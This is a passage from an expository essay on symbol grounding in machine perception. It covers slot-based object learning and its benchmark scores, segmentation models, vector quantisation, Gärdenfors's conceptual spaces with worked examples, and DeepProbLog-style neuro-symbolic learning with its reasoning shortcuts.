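Photographs proved much harder. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) notes that when models learn from scratch both to segment natural images and to represent the segments, the segments do not match the objects. Progress came from using pretrained features, as Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*. The method DINOSAUR, for example, reconstructs DINO's patch embeddings, rather than pixels, from the slots.

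Researchers usually test such methods on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. One common score, the foreground-adjusted Rand index, measures how often the prediction and the human outlines agree on whether two object pixels belong to the same group, corrected for chance. Another, mean best overlap, is calculated by taking the predicted mask that best fits each outlined object, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, and averaging the results.

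Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, trained DINOSAUR three times on DINOv2 features. With seven slots it averaged 39.9 on the Rand index and 28.0 on best overlap. With 35 slots the scores fell to 20.3 and 22.9. They also built a version that first finds parts and then groups them into objects, which scored 41.3 and 27.9. An overlap of 28% is poor, since a mask that covered a whole cup and an equal area of table would score 50%.

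Later methods fit the outlines better. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) measured an overlap of 36.1 for FT-DINOSAUR, which also adjusts the DINOv2 network, against 28.4 for plain DINOSAUR. *HSA* (2026) reports 36.9 with seven slots and a Rand index of 42.7, and compares these scores with those of methods that use no labels. But according to Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, HSA learns with partial supervision, so part of its lead may come from the labels.

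The Rand index also needs care, because it favours models that lump separate objects together. *When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots that cover the same object, and its Rand score rose from 32.24 to 64.11 on one set of synthetic scenes. The paper treats this as a reason to leave the measure out. Earlier methods often lump separate objects together, and *unMORE* (2025) notes that they usually treat two neighbouring chairs as one object.

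Parts such as a cup's handle are the kind of feature Harnad's categorical layer needs, but they are even harder to find. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested their two models that have separate levels for objects and parts, using photographs in which the parts were outlined. The models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts. They assigned over 96% of the parts that could be checked to the right object, but those were less than 1% of all the outlined parts.

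### The challenge from segmentation models

General segmentation models, which learn from large collections of images and masks to outline anything in an image, separate objects far better than slot methods do. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) conclude that the task of separating objects is largely solved. They compared slot methods with two segmentation models on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 scanned household objects. FT-DINOSAUR, a slot method, had a mean best overlap of 29.9. HQES, trained on 151,000 images, reached 63.8 without any training on such scenes, and Meta's Segment Anything Model reached 69.7.

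They then used the masks to classify images with misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. Their program cuts out each object, places it on a grey background and passes it to an image classifier. On the hardest group of bird images, CLIP alone was right 83.6% of the time, and it reached 96.0% with HQES masks. But to get that result, the program chose the mask that made the classifier most confident of the correct answer. When it had to choose without knowing the answer, accuracy was 86.8%, so although the masks were good enough, most of the gain depended on knowing which one to use.

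One reply is that better outlines do not settle what an object is. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues note that a chair is one object for some purposes, and a back, a seat and legs for others. The image alone does not determine the right level of detail, which is as much a problem for slot methods as for segmentation models. A segmentation model learns the level of detail from its training masks, which derive, directly or through an earlier model, from outlines that people helped to make. This is harmless for most engineering purposes, but someone who wants the machine to have meanings of its own might count it as borrowing them from people.

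Rubinstein and colleagues see no need to avoid such help, because infants also use cues beyond still images, such as motion and depth. The comparison is only partly convincing, because motion and depth come from the objects themselves, whereas a training mask reflects, at least indirectly, other people's judgement of where an object ends. A robot that pushes a cup and sees the handle move with the bowl gets evidence that the two belong together without anyone outlining them.

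Another reply is that a robot needs to keep track of objects as well as outline them. *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) tested SAM2, a later version of the Segment Anything Model that follows objects across frames, and found its masks sharper than those of the paper's own slot-based method. But SAM2's object identities did not carry over from scene to scene, and it missed objects absent from the first view until someone prompted it again. These shortcomings are reasons to extend a segmentation model, but they do little to justify using slots to find the outlines.

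### New combinations of familiar properties

Supporters of slots also argue that a system that stores each object separately should cope better with new combinations. If it has learned from red cubes and blue spheres, it should also handle a blue cube. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They generated three kinds of synthetic scene and set aside 20% of the possible objects, such as particular combinations of shape, size and material, for the final test. They made the task harder by training on images that contained progressively smaller shares of the possible objects.

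A transformer then answered questions about the images. It received either DINOv2's 256 patch embeddings, which researchers call dense features, or seven slots that DINOSAUR had made from them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about scenes of unseen objects in CLEVRTex, the kind of scene in which slots helped most:

| Share of possible objects in training | Dense, 2-layer transformer | Slots, 2-layer transformer | Dense, 5-layer transformer | Slots, 5-layer transformer |
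|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

In the other two kinds of scene, slots changed the result by −0.3 to +1.6 points with the small transformer and by −3.5 to +0.4 points with the larger one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better in the harder settings, but with the larger transformer the advantage in the hardest setting was at most 0.4 points. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that slots help when data or computing power is scarce. The comparison may also slightly favour slots, because DINOSAUR was trained on images of each synthetic world and DINOv2 was not. Even a transformer that received the true properties of every object struggled to reach 80% in the hardest version of CLEVRTex, so some of the failures come from the reasoning, not the vision.

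Dense features work better than slots on photographs. Singh and colleagues connected each kind of feature to language models and asked questions about images. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2 answered 61.8% of the questions in GQA correctly with DINOv2 features, 56.3% with the best existing slot method, and 40.3% with random noise instead of an image. On a test that pairs a true caption with a false one, which might assign a property to the wrong object, the scores were 88.1%, 81.2% and 53.3%. The slot method came fairly close given that it supplied seven vectors instead of 196, but it still scored lower on matching properties to objects, which slots should handle best.

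Singh and colleagues also found that good masks did not predict good answers. FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks but did worse than plain DINOSAUR on general questions and on those caption pairs. The comparison covered only four models, so it is weak evidence by itself. *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) explains the result with a cleaner experiment, which kept each method's masks but replaced its slots with the average of the DINOv2 embeddings inside each mask. On MME, a broad test of questions about images, FT-DINOSAUR's score rose from 1,436 to 1,614, while DINOSAUR's rose only from 1,510 to 1,537. So once both methods used the same features, the better masks led to better answers.

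Dev and colleagues attribute the lost information to slot encoding in general, but their own figures suggest that the loss depends on the method. With FT-DINOSAUR, an object's category was predicted correctly 49% of the time from a slot and 61% from the averaged embeddings. With DINOSAUR, both figures were about 63%. Singh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning DINOv2 on a dataset as small as COCO damages its features, which would fit this pattern. The results favour finding the best available masks and averaging dense features inside them.

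Better vision does not remove the binding problem from later layers. When Dev and colleagues blacked out everything in an image that a question did not mention, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL improved from 78.7% to 81.9% on questions about whether an object was present. Swapping only the background embeddings that reached the language model produced a similar gain, so much of the confusion arose after the vision network.

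### Discrete codes

Embeddings and slots still vary continuously, whereas a symbol such as "cup" is either present or absent. Vector quantisation closes this gap by replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built it into a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. If *z* is the vector that the network computes from the input and *e₁*, …, *e_K* are the codebook's entries, then

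*k* = argmin_*j* ‖*z* − *e_j*‖.

The network stores the index *k* and passes the entry *e_k* on to the part that rebuilds the input.

If a codebook has *e₁* = (1, 0), *e₂* = (0, 1) and *e₃* = (1, 1), a patch with *z* = (0.9, 0.3) is at squared distances of 0.10, 1.30 and 0.50 from them, so it gets code 1. A patch at (0.9, −0.4) also gets code 1. Two nearly identical patches at (0.9, 0.49) and (0.9, 0.51) get codes 1 and 3. Quantisation therefore removes small differences within a code's region and exaggerates them at its border.

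The codebook is learned together with the rest of the network. Choosing the nearest entry gives training no gradient to follow, because a tiny change in *z* usually leaves *k* unchanged. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the gradient from *e_k* straight back to *z*, and minimise

reconstruction error + ‖sg[*z*] − *e_k*‖² + β‖*z* − sg[*e_k*]‖²,

where sg marks a quantity that the term must treat as fixed. The middle term moves the chosen entry towards the vector, from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.3) in the example. The last term keeps the vector near its entry, and the experiments used β = 0.25. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, each entry comes to summarise a cluster of the network's outputs.

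With a codebook of 512 entries, the network reduced a 128 by 128 pixel photograph to a 32 by 32 grid of codes. Each code takes 9 bits, so the image took 9,216 bits instead of 393,216, and the rebuilt photographs looked only slightly blurrier. In a similar experiment with speech, the rebuilt recording kept the words but changed the intonation, although the network had received no transcripts.

A code index has some of the properties of a symbol, since it is discrete and its shape is arbitrary. Renumbering the whole codebook would not change how the network works, as long as its lookup table changed to match. But a code index falls short of Harnad's criteria for a symbol system. The network that rebuilds the image receives the entry *e_k* itself, and its output depends on where that vector lies, not on explicit rules for manipulating indices. Van den Oord and colleagues also trained a second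 network to predict which codes follow which, but what that network learned is stored in connection weights, not in rules made of tokens.

The codes also lack a systematic interpretation. In the photograph example, each code covers a square about four pixels wide, so the same index might appear on the rim of a cup, the edge of a spoon and a shadow on the wall. Unlike above(cup, table), no arrangement of the indices makes a statement that could be true or false. Quantising one vector per object would bring the index closer to a name. Even then, the borders between codes would be set to help rebuild the input, so a cup in shadow and a cup in sunlight could receive different codes while a cup and a bowl shared one.

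## Conceptual spaces: a geometric layer between perception and symbols

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed conceptual spaces, in which each axis is a quality such as hue, weight or pitch, an object is a point, and a concept is a region. These axes are meaningful to people, whereas codes learned by compressing images need not correspond to anything a person would name. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) presented the spaces as the higher-level theory of representation that neural networks largely lacked. In a layered design, a network would measure an object's qualities, and the name of the region containing the resulting point would serve as a symbol for the layer above.

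Gärdenfors calls the axes quality dimensions and groups those that belong together into domains, such as the colour domain, which consists of hue, saturation and brightness. A property such as "red" is a region in one domain, while a concept such as "apple" spans several and also includes weights for how much each one matters and information about how they vary together. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) describes the framework as a middle ground that keeps distinctions often lost in purely symbolic or neural models.

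### Distance, prototypes and context

Distance in the space measures how different two objects are. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces*, define it as

*D*(*x*, *y*) = Σ_*j* *W_j* √( Σ_*i* *w_i* (*x_i* − *y_i*)² ),

where the outer sum runs over the domains *j* and the inner sum over the dimensions *i* in each domain. The weights *W_j* and *w_i* determine how much each domain and dimension counts. Similarity falls with distance as *e*^(−*cD*), where *c* is a positive constant.

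Suppose the household robot has to fetch a lemon from a bowl of fruit. It measures each fruit's hue, on a scale from green towards yellow, and its elongation. For simplicity, this example treats the two dimensions as one domain. The typical lemon, or prototype, is at (6, 4) and the typical lime is at (3, 3). The robot finds a fruit at (4, 4), which is shaped like a lemon but greener than most. With both weights equal to 1, the fruit is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 from the lime and √(2² + 0²) = 2.00 from the lemon, so the robot calls it a lime. If the weight on elongation is 4 instead, the distances become √(1 + 4 × 1) ≈ 2.24 and 2.00, and the robot calls the same fruit a lemon.

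The fruit and the prototypes have not moved. This framework represents a change of context as a change of weights. Under a greenish lamp, for instance, hue is a poor guide and elongation should count for more. The formula does not determine the weights, however, so some other part of the robot has to detect the lamp. The result also depends on how the dimensions are combined. Hue and elongation belong to different domains, colour and shape, so Bechberger and Kühnberger would add the two differences. The fruit would then be equally far from the lime (1 + 1 = 2) and the lemon (2 + 0 = 2).

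If the robot gives every fruit the name of the nearest prototype, the whole space divides into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to its prototype than to any other. With hue *h*, elongation *e* and equal weights, the border between lime and lemon is the line 3*h* + *e* = 17. If elongation is weighted four times as heavily as hue, the border becomes 6*h* + 8*e* = 55, which puts (4, 4) on the lemon's side. Gärdenfors and Williams (2001), in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, showed that existing algorithms from computational geometry can build and manage categories of this kind.

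Cells make it easy to add a concept without retraining. With a grapefruit prototype at (6, 1), round yellow fruits would no longer be classified as lemons. But the cells fill the whole space, so a tennis ball at (5, 0) counts as a lime. A prototype is also supposed to be the centre of its region, which a Voronoi cell does not guarantee. If both scales run from 0 to 10, the centre of the lime's cell with equal weights is about (2.1, 4.3), some way from its prototype at (3, 3).

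### The case for convex regions

Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts correspond to convex regions, a condition he calls Criterion P. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the concept of a lemon is convex, a robot that has learned that two points represent lemons can classify every point between them as a lemon. Voronoi cells meet this condition as long as all the prototypes share the same weights. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), Gärdenfors supports the criterion with cognitive experiments, including evidence about how colour space is divided, and by arguing that convex regions are relatively easy to learn.

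Hernández Conde objects in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that regions can stop being convex when different concepts use different weights. In the fruit bowl, suppose elongation has a weight of 4 when the robot compares a fruit with the lime, but a weight of 1 when it compares the fruit with the lemon. A fruit at (3, 0) is 6 from the lime and 5 from the lemon, and one at (3, 6) is 6 from the lime and about 3.6 from the lemon. Both count as lemons, yet the point halfway between them is (3, 3), the lime prototype. Concept-specific weights are plausible, since colour matters more for telling limes from other fruit than for telling cups from bowls. The geometry alone therefore does not guarantee convexity, which is a substantial assumption about how people and machines compare things.

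### Pet fish and polka dot zebras

Logic combines concepts easily but represents typicality poorly. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) explains the difficulty with the example of a pet fish. A typical pet is furry and warm and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish has none of these features, so combining the prototypes of "pet" and "fish" cannot produce its prototype.

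The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith made a sharper version of the argument using fuzzy logic, in which statements have values between 0 and 1. Lieto and colleagues illustrate it with Pina, a zebra covered in polka dots. If the values stand for typicality, "Pina is a polka dot zebra" might have a value of 0.97 and "Pina is a zebra" only 0.2. But the simplest fuzzy logic gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' values, so "Pina is a zebra and a polka dot thing" cannot exceed 0.2. Other logics with ordered truth values have the same limit, since they also never give a conjunction a higher value than either of its parts. Lieto and colleagues add that Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities, do not avoid the problem.

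To fix this, they represent the combined concept as the intersection of the two regions and measure typicality from the centre of that intersection. For example, an animal's pattern could be placed on a single axis from 0 for clean stripes to 10 for clean dots, with zebras occupying 0 to 8 and polka dot things 6 to 10. The regions overlap from 6 to 8, so the centre of the overlap is 7. An animal at 7 is 3 away from the centre of the zebras and 1 away from the centre of the polka dot things. It is therefore a better example of a polka dot zebra than of a zebra or a polka dot thing, which the logics ruled out.

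The remedy still fails for Pina. Her clean dots place her at 10, outside the zebra region, so she does not count as a polka dot zebra. The ideal polka dot zebra, at 7, has a pattern partway between stripes and dots. Stretching the zebra region to 10 would include Pina, but it would also move the region's centre to 5, making the most typical zebra half dotted. With more axes, the region could taper towards the dots so that its centre stayed among the stripes, but the overlap would then taper too, leaving Pina at its tip, far from the overlap's centre. A designer could store the prototypes separately, but would have to give up the idea that a prototype is the centre of its region.

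Lieto and colleagues support their proposal with a drawing of overlapping regions, but did not test it against people's ratings. Another problem is that many people picture a pet fish as a bright orange goldfish because people often keep goldfish, and neither the region for pets nor the region for fish contains that fact. Intersecting the regions therefore avoids the logical limit but does not reliably predict what a typical example of the combined concept looks like.

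### A hammer passes through three areas

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio used a conceptual space to connect a camera to logical descriptions of a scene. *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia* describes Chella and Gaglio's robot architecture, which has three areas. The subconceptual area processes sensor data, the linguistic area uses a logic-based formalism, and the conceptual area lies between them.

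The middle area describes a scene with simple solids called superquadrics. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio, in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*, give the surface of one as

*x* = *a_x* cos^ε₁ η cos^ε₂ ω, *y* = *a_y* cos^ε₁ η sin^ε₂ ω, *z* = *a_z* sin^ε₁ η,

where the angles η and ω sweep over the surface. The three lengths *a_x*, *a_y* and *a_z* determine the solid's size, and the two exponents determine its shape. When both exponents are 1 the solid is an ellipsoid, and when both are small it is close to a box. A small ε₁ with ε₂ = 1 gives a cylinder. Six more numbers give the solid's position and orientation. Each solid is thus a point with eleven coordinates, which Chella and colleagues call a "knoxel", by analogy with a pixel.

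If the camera faces a hammer lying on a bench, the system would handle the scene as follows:

1. In the subconceptual area, low-level vision algorithms extract edges, contours and textures from the pixels, and further processing fits two solids to the hammer.
2. The conceptual area now contains two knoxels. One lies in the region for cylinders, and the other might lie in the region for boxes.
3. The linguistic area stores the description of a hammer as something with a handle and a head. Since the cylinder could be a handle, the system forms the hypothesis that a hammer is present.
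4. A focus of attention then searches the conceptual space for a knoxel that could be the head.
5. When it finds one, the system has enough evidence to assert in its logical language that the scene contains a hammer.

The focus of attention can also follow learned associations. If hammers have often appeared beside boxes, the system looks for a box after finding a hammer. Chella and colleagues implemented both kinds of search with an associative neural network. Their distance formula weights shape and position separately, so setting the position weight to zero makes two identical hammer heads match wherever they lie.

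The symbol "hammer" here depends on measurements of the scene, unlike the robot's token "cup" in a purely symbolic program. The regions for simple shapes also seem to fit Criterion P, since Chella and colleagues found that a single-layer perceptron, a network that can draw only flat borders, could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart.

Composite objects are harder to describe. The system represents a hammer as a pair of regions, one for the handle and one for the head. Chella and colleagues consider the relation between the parts to be implicit in their coordinates. But a pair of independent regions accepts any handle with any head, even if they lie at opposite ends of the bench. Harnad's definition of "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes" has the same fault. The architecture can correct it more easily because the coordinates record where each part is, but it still needs an explicit condition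 on the distance and angle between the parts. Superquadrics also limit what the system can describe, since they can represent the solid parts of a hammer but not the hollow of a cup.

### Relaxing convexity

Many implementations of conceptual spaces were each built for a single application and left out parts of the theory. Bechberger and Kühnberger wrote a general implementation with public source code, but dropped the theory's convexity requirement.

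Their reason was that convex regions could not represent correlations between domains. Children tend to grow taller with age, so on a chart of age against height the concept "child" is a slanted band. Because Bechberger and Kühnberger add the distances in different domains, a point counts as lying between two others whenever it lies between them on each axis. Every convex region across age and height is then a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A rectangle that covers ages 0 to 14 and heights from 50 to 170 cm includes a two-year-old who is 160 cm tall.

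Bechberger and Kühnberger replaced convex regions with star-shaped ones, which need only contain everything between each of their points and a central area. In practice, a concept's core is a union of boxes that all overlap. For "child", one box could cover ages 0 to 8 and heights from 50 to 130 cm, and another ages 6 to 14 and heights from 110 to 170 cm. The boxes overlap from 6 to 8 years and from 110 to 130 cm, and neither contains the tall two-year-old. Convex regions would work with straight-line distance, under which a slanted ellipse is convex, but Bechberger and Kühnberger cite psychological evidence for adding the distances from each domain. They call the change a minimal departure from Gärdenfors.

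Their concepts also have soft edges. A point's membership in a concept with core *S* is

μ(*x*) = μ₀ · max over *y* in *S* of *e*^(−*cD*(*x*, *y*)),

where μ₀ is the highest possible membership, usually 1. The tennis ball now gets a low score for both "lime" and "lemon" if it is far from their cores. The program can intersect concepts, merge them, and calculate how far one lies inside another. For example, it treats "apples are red" as true to the degree that the region for "apple" lies inside the region for "red".

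The program can also combine concepts whose cores do not overlap, which seems to be what Pina requires. It widens both regions until they meet and uses the place where they meet as the new core. Suppose that zebras occupy 0 to 2 on the pattern axis and polka dot things 8 to 10, with *c* = 0.5. The regions meet at 5, where membership in each is *e*^(−0.5 × 3) ≈ 0.22. The highest possible membership in "polka dot zebra" is therefore 0.22, and an animal halfway between stripes and dots receives it. Pina, at 10, scores about 0.02, the same as her score for "zebra", so in this example the formula reproduces the limit that the geometry was meant to remove.

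The accompanying demonstration uses a small space of fruits whose three dimensions are hue, roundness and sweetness. Its concepts are specified by hand, so it shows how the operations work but not how a machine would acquire the regions.

### The proposal for a common language

Lieto and colleagues argue more broadly that conceptual spaces offer a common language for cognitive architectures, some of which, like Soar, use mainly symbols, while others use neural networks or a mix of the two. They argue that a shared geometric layer would let these representations work together. A symbol could name a region of the space, and the units of some neural networks could act as prototypes. In a radial basis function network, for instance, each unit responds more strongly the closer the input is to a stored point.

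They also propose the layer as a single framework for interpreting diagrams, mental images and other picture-like representations. If C sits to the right of B and B to the right of A, C is usually to the right of A, but around a small circular table C may be sitting opposite A. Writing logical rules for every such arrangement would take many detailed statements, whereas the answer can be read directly from a map of the seats. Similarly, an object that moves or changes colour traces a path through the space, so a robot that loses sight of a cup behind a jug could extend the cup's path to predict where it will reappear.

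Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, recommend a conceptual-space layer to researchers who are trying to agree on what cognitive architectures have in common. They point to DUAL PECCS, which already implements some of these ideas. It categorises things by typicality in a conceptual space and by deduction in a symbolic knowledge base, and it works with the memories of two architectures, ACT-R and CLARION. They accept that conceptual spaces still contain much less knowledge than large symbolic databases.

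Conceptual spaces look more useful as a shared method of categorisation than as a common language into which every architecture could translate all it knows. DUAL PECCS, for example, keeps its symbolic knowledge base and does its deduction there. A region can represent "cup", and a region of pairs could represent above(cup, table), but it is less clear which region would represent "no cup is on the table". Lieto and colleagues also acknowledge that some hybrid architectures already handle limited combination together with typicality, so their case for the extra layer rests more heavily on diagrams, which those architectures handle less well.

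### Who chooses the dimensions?

In all these systems, people selected the dimensions. Chella and colleagues chose the eleven parameters of a superquadric, and they list the correct choice of dimensions among the open problems. Lieto and colleagues set aside the question of how a system acquires its dimensions. This matters for grounding as well as engineering, because a designer who decides that hue and elongation are the relevant qualities has supplied some of the interpretation that the machine was supposed to supply, which Taddeo and Floridi's condition forbids.

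Psychologists often derive the space by asking people how similar pairs of colours or tastes are, then positioning the items so that the distances match the answers. Collecting these judgements for thousands of concepts would be slow. The method also suits perception better than abstract thought, since a strategy, for example, has no obvious equivalent of hue. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), which applies the framework to chess strategies, notes that choosing dimensions is especially difficult when the relevant qualities are not perceptual or physical.

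Learned embeddings avoid the choice, so they might make the layer redundant. Lieto and colleagues argued in 2017 that word embeddings could not replace it, because their individual axes have no meaning and they capture little more than similarity between words. Recent work weakens the point about axes by showing that a quality can correspond to a direction that combines many of an embedding's coordinates, even if no single coordinate measures it.

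In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) looked for such directions in language models. To measure sweetness, they took the dot product of a model's embedding of the phrase "a very sweet food" and its embedding of a food such as "banana". The result is the banana's position on the sweetness axis. One could instead compute the direction from a few example foods, but if bananas were the only sweet ones, the direction might represent yellowness.

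When Kumar and colleagues first used the method to compare pairs of foods on six taste dimensions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model put them in the right order 53.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The phrases and the foods occupied different parts of the embedding space. The researchers then trained the model on 123 properties that GPT-4o had generated, each with seven examples. "Long river", for example, came with the Nile and the Amazon, and with wrong descriptions such as "short river". Accuracy rose to 72.4%, although none of this training focused on taste.

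A version of the model with further training on other kinds of perceptual ranking gave 590 foods sweetness scores that correlated with people's ratings at 0.752. Most errors concerned moderately sweet foods. People rated coffee with sugar as much less sweet than the model predicted, and cola as sweeter. Kumar and colleagues did not formally evaluate degrees of a quality for the other dimensions. They also left for later whether distances in the extracted space match human judgements of similarity, which a conceptual space is meant to capture.

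Their results suggest that a conceptual space could be a way of reading an embedding instead of a separate module. Such a reading would still be useful, because the robot that discounts hue under a greenish lamp needs hue as a separate quantity, which an unlabelled embedding does not provide. But Kumar and colleagues had to specify sweetness by name, because their method only finds where a chosen quality lies in the embedding, and people still have to choose the qualities.

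### Concept regions inside trained networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) looked for Gärdenfors's regions in networks that were not designed to contain them. They tested networks for images, speech, text, body movement and blood cells. They took pairs of items that a network assigned to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between the two representations, and fed those points through the rest of the network. The convexity score is the share of points that the network still assigned to the class. For a second score, they linked each item to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how much of the shortest path between two items in a class stayed within that class.

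Both scores were well above those for random labels in every kind of network, and training on the class labels generally raised them. The final layer is less informative, because the way it chooses a class always produces convex regions. Tětková and colleagues also found that classes with more convex regions before training on the labels were recognised better after it. The correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, reports the lead researcher's suggestion that convexity might indicate a model's potential for a task, but correlations this weak would make it a poor guide by itself.

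The regions may also have something in common with human concepts. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how closely the networks match human behavioural data.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, suggest that DINOv2's patch embeddings are organised much as Gärdenfors proposed. In their account, a patch of a rabbit's fur might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its embedding is the sum of these positions. The architecture makes this plausible because each self-attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which always lies within their convex hull, and the network then adds the outputs of several heads.

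Fel and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They reconstructed an image's patch embeddings from mixtures of ten typical points about as accurately as a standard method did with a dictionary of 32,000 features. They also found that a straight line between two embeddings soon leaves the area where real embeddings lie. Because a sum of convex regions is itself convex, this finding would count against the hypothesis if all images drew on the same regions, but Fel and colleagues suppose that different images draw on different sets.

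Even if the hypothesis is right, the dimensions still have to be chosen. Fel and colleagues show that the embeddings in one layer do not determine which regions produced them, just as a regular hexagon is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments. They propose using the attention weights and earlier layers to choose between the possible decompositions, so that the network's computation would determine the regions instead of a designer.

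## Learning which symbol fits a perception from the answers alone

The designer of a conceptual space chooses the qualities that matter. In neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logic, the network learns those qualities in training. The designer supplies the symbols and the rules for deriving an answer from them, and the network has to learn which perceptions each symbol fits. Harnad's networks were given the correct name for every image, whereas these networks are usually given only the correct answer to a question that depends on several names.

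### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, which introduced a programming language that adds neural networks to probabilistic logic. A training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and their total. For images of a 3 and a 5, the label is 8, and nobody tells the system which digit either image shows. The program has one rule:

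addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.

The rule states that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z is A + B. A neural network computes the predicate "digit" by giving each image a probability for each of the ten digits, and people wrote the rest.

Every pair of digits with the right total is a possible explanation of the answer, and the system adds up their probabilities:

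P(total = *z*) = Σ_(*a* + *b* = *z*) P(X shows *a*) · P(Y shows *b*).

Suppose the network assigns image A a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2, and image B a probability of 0.7 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 1. The digits total 3 if A is a 1 and B is a 2, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or if A is a 2 and B is a 1, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is therefore 3 with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

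If the label is 3, training tries to reduce the error −log 0.62 ≈ 0.48. The logic layer first calculates how much the 0.62 would change with each of the network's outputs. For the probability that A is a 1, the rate of change is 0.7, the probability that B is a 2. For the probability that A is a 2, the rate is only 0.3, the probability that B is a 1. The logic layer passes these rates to the digit network, and backpropagation, the usual method for tracing an error to a network's weights, continues from there. The effect is the same as training on image A with the label "1 with probability 0.90, 2 with probability 0.10", because "1 and 2" accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62.

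Training on the answer therefore strengthens whichever reading the network already considers most probable. If the network had instead assigned "2 and 1" the higher probability by the same margin, the total would still have had probability 0.62, and training would have reinforced the wrong reading. Only other examples containing the same digits could correct the error.

The same procedure can train ordinary probabilities in the program. In a game that Manhaeve and colleagues describe, a player flips two coins, draws a ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. The system receives only pictures of the coins and whether the player won. If it assigns the two coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of showing heads, and the ball a probability of 0.5 of being red, the player wins with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Changing the first coin's probability would change this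 result the most, so that coin's picture has the largest effect on training.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared the addition program with a conventional network that classifies each pair of images directly as one of the 19 possible totals, and report that DeepProbLog performed significantly better. DeepProbLog's digit network can also be reused for multi-digit numbers without further training, because only the rule has to change.

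The sum over explanations can have an enormous number of terms when a rule involves many symbols, so several designs avoid or approximate it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares three alternatives. Semantic Loss uses the sum only during training, as a penalty on an ordinary network, so the network may break the rule after training. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive learning works backwards from the answer. If the network reads two images as 1 and 1 but their total is 3, it looks for a similar pair that adds up to 3 and trains the network on that pair. In all three designs, the evidence about the symbols still comes only from the answers.

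### When right answers leave the symbols open

A network can learn the wrong symbols and still get the answers right. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) named this failure a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and must give the digits' exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Swapping both digits never changes whether they differ, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 answers every question correctly, and more examples cannot expose the mistake.

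Addition rules out a wrong mapping if the training data includes every pair of digits. Let *f*(*i*) be the digit that the network assigns to images of *i*. For a pair of equal digits, the correct sum requires 2*f*(*i*) = 2*i*, so *f*(*i*) = *i*. Exclusive-or does not fix the mapping this way, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give 0.

The argument depends on one network reading each image separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network that receives both images at once could read every pair with a total of 10 as 8 and 2, and never learn to read digits. The argument also depends on the training examples. If they include only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then does the same for 3 and 2.

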